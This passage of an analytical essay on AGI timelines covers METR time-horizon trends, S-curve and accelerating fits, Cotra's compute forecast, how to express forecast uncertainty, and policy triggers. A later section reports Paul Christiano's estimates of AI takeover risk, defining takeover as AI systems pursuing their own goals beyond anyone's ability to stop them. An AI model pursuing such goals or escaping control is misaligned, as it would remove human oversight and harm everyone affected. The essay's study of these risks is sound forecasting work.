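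Opus 4.6 could already do most of the tasks, so a few results had a large effect on the estimate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Surprisingly, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of occasionally failing, lowered the horizon to 9 hours. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

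The next model's horizon was even harder to measure. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

Uncertainty about the length of models' time horizons has surprisingly little effect on estimates of how fast those horizons are growing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is because if every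 task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, it would understate how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

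In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, some much longer than before and some more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites press coverage reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued, at a faster pace, for a year and a half after METR first described it.

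### Checkable tasks and real work

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and most of METR's earlier tasks could be checked this way. Its November tests included some that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AGI has to be good at work that calls for judgment, a time horizon measured on checkable software tasks doesn't show how close it is.

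Tests on real work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into METR's units and estimates that on September 1 the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the real-work horizon implied by OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one implied by Google's (about 9 minutes).

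The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was about a tenth of its horizon at 50%. With the same ratio, a model that can do 40-hour tasks half the time could do tasks of about four hours 80% of the time. That is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, or more than four doublings.

If performance on real work lagged behind performance on the tests by a constant factor, a forecaster could add the extra doublings. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest, so the growth rate may differ too. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead of the others.

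### Exponential or S-shaped

Real-world exponential growth eventually slows, often following an S-shaped curve that climbs ever faster up to a turning point and then levels off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the time horizon might already have passed its turning point. They fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the turning point at June 6, 2025.

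Their S-curve fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, but they say this comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, a 10% error on a model with a three-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was only seconds. Their curve therefore mostly follows the last few models, while METR's gives the early ones as much weight as the late ones. An S-curve also has one more adjustable number than an exponential, and they tested both curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

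Later models ruled out this particular curve. An S-curve of this type is halfway to its ceiling at the turning point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, already had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours when the paper came out, though the interval was very wide. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval is 5.3 hours, which is above the ceiling.

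Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves. One represents the basic language model and the other its training in step-by-step reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The first curve had its turning point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. They proved that the product of several such curves, each starting to rise as the last one flattens, keeps growing rapidly until the final turning point. A long exponential trend may therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, and would end if the next one didn't come.

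This model matched METR's trend until about July 2026 and then predicted a plateau. METR's November results show no sign of one. Either reasoning kept improving for longer than the model allowed, or a newer advance drove the later growth, in which case the general idea could still be right. The paper's stated aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, rather than to make a rigorous forecast, and it called continued exponential growth plausible. It was still right that the data available in February couldn't rule out a plateau.

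Nobody could have ruled it out, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. Let E be the value the exponential would have reached and L the ceiling of the S-curve. The S-curve's value is

E/(1 + E/L)

When the exponential has reached 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 1% below it. At 10% of the ceiling, the difference is 9%. At the turning point, where E equals L, the S-curve is at half the exponential's value and has just one doubling left before its ceiling. METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a forecaster might not notice the difference until growth was nearly over. Fitting a ceiling to the early data doesn't help, because, as METR points out, tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. Someone who expects a plateau soon needs evidence about its cause, such as a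 shortage of money or chips. (Without such evidence, the alternative is a rule like Lindy's law, with all its dependence on the starting date.)

### Curves that speed up

Some forecasters instead expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then grows a thousandfold in 26 months and a millionfold in 35. The doubling times add up to 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, by which time the horizon is infinite.

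This almost removes the problem of the unknown destination. If doublings took a steady four months, a forecaster who couldn't choose between those two goals would be unsure of the date by 40 months, but here the difference is only nine months. However, that narrow range depends on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the reduction is 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months, and if it is 20%, after 20 months.

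The data will be slow to show which figure is right. Five doublings take 16 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 20 months if they are all the same length. After 16 months, the accelerating trend is therefore only about one doubling ahead, which is within the error of many of METR's estimates. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fitted clearly better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The faster doublings since then could be the start of such a curve, or a single change of pace when developers started training models to reason.

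The main reason to expect continued acceleration is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI, as in the feedback equation. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

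This is much better support than a curve that happens to fit, although it still doesn't show how soon the speed will double again.

### Cotra's forecast from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Yudkowsky attacked for trying to date something that cannot be dated, measured progress by computing power instead of task length. Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and used it to work out how much computation training a transformative AI might take with 2020 methods. Her range ran from roughly 10^24 operations, the computation one brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41, the computation performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution. She assigned most of the probability to values in between, which assumed neural networks about as powerful as a brain that learn from far more experience than a child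 gets.

She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, which depended on three rates:

- The computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, until it hit a limit set by the size of the economy.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years.

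The result was a median of about 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra correctly bet that developers would keep getting better results by training larger neural networks, which many people doubted in 2020. Her forecast of spending in 2025 was far more accurate than the one superforecasters made two years after hers, and hardware has improved only slightly faster than she assumed. Her one large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Her figures imply that algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year, whereas Genewein and colleagues put the actual rate at about three. In 2020 the best evidence came from image recognition, where the computation needed for a given score had halved about every 16 months, and Cotra assumed a slower pace for transformative AI. Alexander, who reviewed the forecast in 2026, also attributed most of the error to algorithmic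 progress and thought that the other assumptions had held up well against critics.

A rough calculation shows how much that one input matters. From 2025, Cotra's rates multiply to about 2.4 a year (1.3 for hardware, 1.4 for spending and 1.3 for algorithms), which gives a more than 20-billion-fold increase by 2052. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, with the other rates unchanged, the same increase is complete in 2039. Counting the faster progress from 2020 brings the date forward to about 2036. Cotra's own model was more complicated and let some of the growth level off. One wrong rate can therefore account for about 16 years, and the error was in the direction Yudkowsky had expected.

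But correcting the growth rate doesn't make 2036 a good forecast, because the amount of computation AGI needs is still a guess. The range from 10^24 to 10^41 spans 17 factors of ten, which would take about 44 years to cross at Cotra's pace and 16 at the roughly elevenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues calculate. Faster growth narrows the range of dates even though no one has learned more about how much computation AGI needs.

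Developers do learn something about how much computation AGI requires when they reach an amount that might have been enough and AGI doesn't appear. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times as much computation to train GPT-4 in 2022 as a brain performs while growing up. GPT-4 was not AGI, so a childhood's worth of computation was clearly not enough with the methods of the time. This rules out the bottom of the range of possible requirements but leaves most of it open.

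### How far ahead a trend reaches

Cotra has also made much shorter-term forecasts. On January 14, 2026, she predicted METR's time horizon for the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40.

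Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours. If both models' horizon estimates were exact, the horizon had doubled in two months. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally because the interval was so wide, but she still thought her forecast had been too low.

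By November, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about a working week, roughly the top of Cotra's range. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance to a result above 40 hours, so a result near 40 doesn't mean her forecast was bad. Even the seven-month trend, which she had judged too slow, was off by only a factor of about two after a year.

The same approach gives a forecast for 2027. Suppose the true horizon is between 20 and 80 hours at the start of December 2026 and doubles every 3.6 to 7 months. By the end of 2027, it would be between about 70 and 980 hours, or roughly two working weeks to six months. By the end of 2028, it would be between six working weeks and five years. These ranges are wide, and they assume that the trend neither stops nor speeds up beyond its recent pace. But they would still be useful to a company deciding which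 software projects to hand over to AI next year.

To predict a date for AGI, a forecaster would also have to say which task length corresponds to it and whether software tasks are the right ones to measure. A longer run of METR's data would improve the estimate of speed but wouldn't resolve either question. Tests of judgment and real work could help, though most are too new to have a trend.

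## A wide forecast, a range of probabilities, or no number

Someone who doesn't know how far away AGI is can express that uncertainty by spreading one probability distribution over many decades, giving a range of probabilities for each date, or declining to give odds. The choice affects how the forecaster learns from new evidence and whether anyone can use the forecast to plan.

### One wide distribution

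Toby Ord argues for the wide distribution in the Forethought essay, in three steps:

1. Well-informed people disagree by decades. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI resembling a country full of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.
2. Nobody can reasonably claim to see better than all the others. When two equally good forecasters disagree, each is the one who sees less clearly about half the time, and a narrow forecast leaves almost no room for that.
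3. Most of these people hold wide views anyway. Epoch AI summarized the leading estimates for transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

Ord concludes that everyone should hold a wide forecast, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail. He gives his own forecast and one from Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI early.

| | Ord | Kokotajlo, as Ord reports |
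|---|---|---|
| Target | AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Median | 2038 | 2030 |
| 80% interval | 3 to 100 years away | 2027 to some time after 2050 |

Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when AGI would come. Ord admits that this conclusion undersells the forecast, but he prefers it to "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

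The third step adds less than it seems to. If experts hold wide views partly because they have noticed other experts disagreeing, the third step partly repeats the first.

A more serious objection to the second step is that one side may have better evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before 2032 and another gives it 10%. Someone who trusts them equally should say 50%. If past predictions favor the first forecaster by four to one, as the Math Olympiad result favored specialists over superforecasters, the answer rises to 74%.

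There is some evidence that certain groups forecast AI progress better than others. When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters kept underestimating scores on AI benchmarks even after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. But they warn that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to AGI. They cite a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. The record is a reason to give some forecasters more weight, but not to ignore the rest.

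#### What a wide forecast still claims

Even a wide forecast makes definite claims. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If it hasn't already arrived, his figures imply an annual chance of about 3.5% for the first three years, 6% from then until 2038, and less than 2% for most of the following century. Ignorance alone can't explain why the annual chance should be more than three times as high in the mid-2030s as in the 2060s.

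Ord's three steps don't lead to 2038 either. A forecaster could be just as humble and give a median of 2070, with an 80% interval from 10 to 400 years. The steps support a wide forecast, but where to center it has to come from evidence about AI or from a starting estimate such as Davidson's.

A forecaster who defers to experts has to update when they do. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had hardly changed, but by November 10 they gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. In the forecast Ord reports, Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of reaching nearly the same target, with a deadline one year later. Anyone who based a wide forecast partly on Kokotajlo's views in early 2026 should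 have shifted some probability to earlier dates by the end of the year.

### A range of probabilities

Some people think that even a wide distribution is too precise. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost, but nobody has similar records for a new kind of business. John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some probabilities have no numerical value. In a 1937 article he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or when a new invention would become obsolete.

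In the theory of imprecise probability, a forecaster holds a set of probabilities instead of one. The set is like a committee in which each member has an exact probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, but the committee reports only its lowest and highest figures. A forecaster who can't choose between the formulas for turning ignorance into probabilities might say that the chance of AGI within ten years is between 3% and 40%.

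Giving a range of probabilities is more honest about where the numbers come from, but it makes learning from evidence awkward. Here is how that range changes when the whole committee sees evidence favoring AGI within ten years.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Lowest member | Highest member | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 3% | 40% | 37 points |
| 10 | 24% | 87% | 63 points |
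| 100 | 76% | 99% | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

The range widens before it narrows, so fairly strong evidence leaves the forecaster sounding less certain than before. Very strong evidence eventually brings the members' probabilities together. But if the committee starts with every probability between 0 and 100%, which seems the natural choice for someone who knows nothing, no finite amount of evidence will narrow the range, a problem philosophers call inertia. However strong the evidence is, some member started out skeptical enough to remain unconvinced.

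The usual solution is to leave out the most stubborn members. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a well-known way of doing this in the 1990s, with a setting that controls how quickly the committee learns. With the setting at 1 and 70 years of failure since 1956, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is between 0 and 12.5%. Lindy's law also gives the upper figure. The lower figure stays at zero until AGI arrives. Someone still has to choose the setting and the starting year, and counting from 2012 raises the upper figure to 42%.

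Evidence that seems irrelevant can also affect ranges strangely. Suppose an insider knows whether a secret model has passed some test, and an outsider puts the chance that it passed anywhere between 10% and 90%. The insider tosses a fair coin out of sight, and the outsider puts the chance of heads at exactly 50%. The insider then says either "heads and passed, or tails and failed" or "heads and failed, or tails and passed", whichever is true. Either statement widens the outsider's estimate for heads to 10–90%. The outsider knew in advance that this would happen, but had no reason to give up the 50% before hearing the statement.

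Defenders of ranges can accept these results in order to avoid inventing numbers. The results matter less if a forecaster uses a range mainly to show how much an answer depends on its assumptions. That is a good use of a range, and it doesn't require believing that only a range is rational.

But a decision may need more than a range. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrives within ten years and would otherwise be useless. On average, the spending pays off if the chance of AGI in that time is above 10%, and the range from 3% to 40% includes chances above and below that. A government that planned for the worst case would act as if it believed the chance was 40%, while one that waited until even the lowest figure passed 10% would act as if it believed the chance was 3%.

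### Declining to give a number

A forecaster could avoid these difficulties by giving no odds. The classic reply is the philosopher Frank Ramsey's argument, from the 1920s, that people's willingness to bet reveals how strongly they believe something. On this view, the government that refuses to spend the $1 billion has shown that it puts the chance below 10%, whatever its ministers say in public.

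This reply is partly right. A choice does show whether the person making it thinks the chance is above or below a threshold, but only if the observer knows everything else that went into it. The ministers may doubt that the preparations would work or have a better use for the money. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts can reasonably choose differently because their aims and tolerance for risk differ.

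Even a direct bet may not reveal a single figure. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives within ten years. Someone might buy it for up to $3, sell it for $40 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. That person's behavior reveals a range. (Bets about AGI are especially hard to interpret, because winning money may not be much use to someone who expects AI to end the economy or the human race.)

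There is also a practical case for planning without agreed odds. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for an early arrival of AGI as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. The planners disagree about how likely that war is, but they prepare for it anyway. They look for possibilities that are plausible, would have large consequences and need preparation.

This is sensible, but calling a scenario "plausible" already requires a rough estimate of its probability. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan and not for an invasion from space because they think the war is much more likely. They need a better estimate when they divide a budget, since a 1% chance and a 40% chance justify different amounts of spending.

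Declining to give odds also makes it easy to act on whichever date is most convenient. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider a year without an eruption credible. This is close to what Scott Alexander calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. A mayor who had to write down 20% and multiply it by the number of residents would find it harder to do nothing.

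### What a narrow forecast has to get right

A narrow forecast is not wrong just because it is narrow. One way to judge it is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the year the event happened. Higher scores are better, and forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they really believe.

Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within the next 50 years. One forecaster spreads the probability evenly, at 2% a year. Another puts 90% on a three-year window, at 30% a year, and spreads the remaining 10% over the other 47 years, at about 0.21% a year.

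If AGI arrives in the window, the second forecaster gave the right year 15 times as much probability as the first, and scores higher by ln 15, or 2.71. If it arrives in any other year, the second forecaster gave it 9.4 times less and scores lower by ln 9.4, or 2.24. With q as the chance that the window is right, the two are level when

2.71q = 2.24(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.45. The narrow forecast is therefore better only if such windows are right more than about 45% of the time.

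| Probability on the three-year window | Gain if the window is right | Loss if it is wrong | How often it must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.71 | 0.34 | 17% |
| 60% | 2.30 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 90% | 2.71 | 2.24 | 45% |
| 99% | 2.80 | 4.54 | 62% |

Going from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to the gain and doubles the loss.

It may seem odd that someone who claims 90% and is right only half the time still beats the even spread. The reason is that the even spread gives the window just 6%, which is even further from the truth. Someone who said 50% would beat both. An even spread is also a weak opponent, since Ord's forecast already gives 10% to the next three years. Against his forecast, the person who says 90% has to be right half the time. (This assumes that the two forecasts differ only in how much they give to those three years.)

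Late forecasts face a stricter test. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the next five years and Ord gives it 20%. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, the forecaster gains very little, because Ord also thought that was likely. If it does arrive, the forecaster loses heavily. Forecasts like this must be right 89% of the time to break even.

Nobody can check how often forecasts of AGI come true, because AGI will arrive at most once. A forecaster who gives a narrow window therefore needs either a good record on similar questions or strong evidence for that window. Raising Ord's 10% for the next three years to 90% would take evidence that is 81 times as probable if AGI arrives in those years as if it doesn't. A measured list of the remaining steps might be enough, if people already knew how to do each one. Fermi had something like this in the last months before the first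 reactor ran. A confident forecast that AGI is far off could rest on a necessary step that nobody can speed up, such as building a machine that takes twenty years to complete.

### Near and late forecasts in November 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge, and anyone who tries to stop them has as little chance as one person against the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

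A week later, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years at nearly 50% if AI companies take no steps to prevent it.

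These forecasts are alarming but not narrow. Christiano leaves two-thirds of the probability for later dates, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that he took care to stress how uncertain the timing is. By the logarithmic score, putting one-third on a single year does better on average than spreading the probability evenly over fifty years if the true chance for that year is above 12%. If the year passes without superintelligence, that will count only slightly against Christiano, favoring a skeptic who gave it 3% by about 1.5 to 1. Superintelligence within the year would favor Christiano over that skeptic by 11 to 1. If developers do slow down, the forecast won't have been tested.

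Ord's forecast from early 2026 implies a chance of about 3.5% for a single year, and raising that to one-third takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to METR's report on Anthropic and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the acceleration that METR reported had less than a 4% chance of happening. If that figure was sound, and if such acceleration is almost certain in the year before superintelligence, the likelihood ratio is at least 25. But the team suspects that its model was wrong, and if AI research often speeds up this much without leading to superintelligence soon, the ratio could be far lower.

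Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes this last link. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but is now less comfortable with that position and thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. The objection to a 2027 date holds even if METR is right, because its findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with late timelines usually doubt that an AI superb at AI research would quickly become superb at everything else, because it would need real-world data that takes time to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about this second step. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance of being complete by the end of 2027 should give superintelligence by then a 25% chance, and more evidence about the first step can raise that to 50% at most.

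Tadepalli's objection is a good reason to be cautious about 2027, but it doesn't make a late date likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a little under a 50% chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that some people are wrongly treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome, and that giving it practically no chance is a clear mistake.

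Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Developments that company leaders predicted were six months away took one to three times that long. If the same were true of longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years.

Confident forecasts that AGI will arrive late need at least as much support as confident early ones. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* gives reasons to distrust some early forecasts, but putting that chance at 5% or less also requires a good reason to think that a specific missing ability will take longer than five years to build. Erdil's median of 2045 is less open to this objection because it is compatible with a substantial chance of an early arrival.

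### Acting before anyone agrees on a date

Some decisions don't depend on knowing the date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for a standard AI textbook, compares AGI to a spaceship that astronomers have seen and that will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about it at once. They might leave most of the work for later, but they would want to know which work takes thirty years.

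The comparison supports early thinking better than early spending. It also assumes that everyone has seen the ship. Yudkowsky used Russell's example in a 2017 essay, and one reader objected that nobody could yet be sure AGI was coming at all. That objection is weaker now that some leading researchers think AGI may be a year away, but people still disagree about what current AI progress shows.

Yudkowsky's main claim in that essay was that this disagreement would last until the end. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room, then let smoke into it. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of the real subjects reacted.

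Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they watch each other and see calm faces. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. People could dispute every sign short of AGI itself, and those waiting for a clear signal would wait too long.

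He suggested a test for people who feel too unsure to act. They imagine believing that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone else shares this belief and agrees about what to do. If acting now feels much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what stopped them.

The events of November 2026 fit Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well. METR's report changed many forecasts within days, which is about as close to an alarm as AI has come. Yet Tadepalli thought people were changing their minds too fast, Mowshowitz thought they should have done so months earlier, and Christiano admitted that few people shared his view that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now. However, Yudkowsky also expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become respectable only very shortly before AGI arrived. It has been respectable for some time,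 so he was wrong about that unless AGI is now very close.

#### Triggers

People respond to fire alarms partly because they practiced as children. Governments could likewise decide in advance which developments would make them change their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that officials reconsider any plan that assumes a late date once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

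The first trigger may be close. GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, so a horizon of two to three weeks is 1 to 1.6 doublings away. That would take four to six months at the recent pace and seven to eleven at the older one. But AI has already converted a 500,000-line program from one language to another, which would have taken people far longer than a few weeks. Whether this meets the trigger depends on how much supervision the phrase "on its own" allows.

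Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic responses to AI milestones. AI systems have passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to choose a threshold in advance, people argue about its significance when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They recommend that crossing a threshold should force a review instead of a particular action.

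They also match the trigger to the kind of decision. Security agencies should respond as soon as a dangerous ability exists, even if only inside a company, and should plan for the earlier plausible dates. Support for research can continue whatever the date. Help for workers can wait for measurable job losses, but governments have to create the unemployment insurance and retraining programs beforehand, which takes years.

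#### Hedging and the cost of being early

Ord recommends hedging, which here means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

Ord stresses the value of slower projects. He almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might come too soon, and he is now glad he wrote it. A new book would take about five years to have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A quick project worth half the book's full value would be the better choice only if the chance of arrival within five years were above 50%. Some forecasters already put it above 50%, so the date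 does matter for this decision.

One critic of Ord's essay thinks most people should concentrate on early dates even if the forecast is wide. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the world will have changed less, and an early arrival is more dangerous, so each person can do more good by preparing for one. Work aimed at an early date also usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. These are good reasons to lean toward early dates, but they are weaker for projects where getting the date wrong does a lot of harm.

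Sarma and colleagues describe several such harms. Early regulation can favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. The argument that it is better to be too early than too late can also justify almost any sacrifice, since even a tiny chance of catastrophe outweighs it in theory. Forecasts of an early date may even help bring that date forward by attracting money and talent. When a widely publicized year passes without the predicted event, people may stop listening to whoever named it, which Ord expects to happen with *AI 2027*.

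Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback for a later date. Better computer security at AI companies easily passes this test, because stolen models and methods would be a problem in any year. Christiano wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until that security is in place, which he thinks would take at least several months and perhaps a year. If superintelligence turns out to be decades away, the pause will have delayed progress on those algorithms by up to a year.
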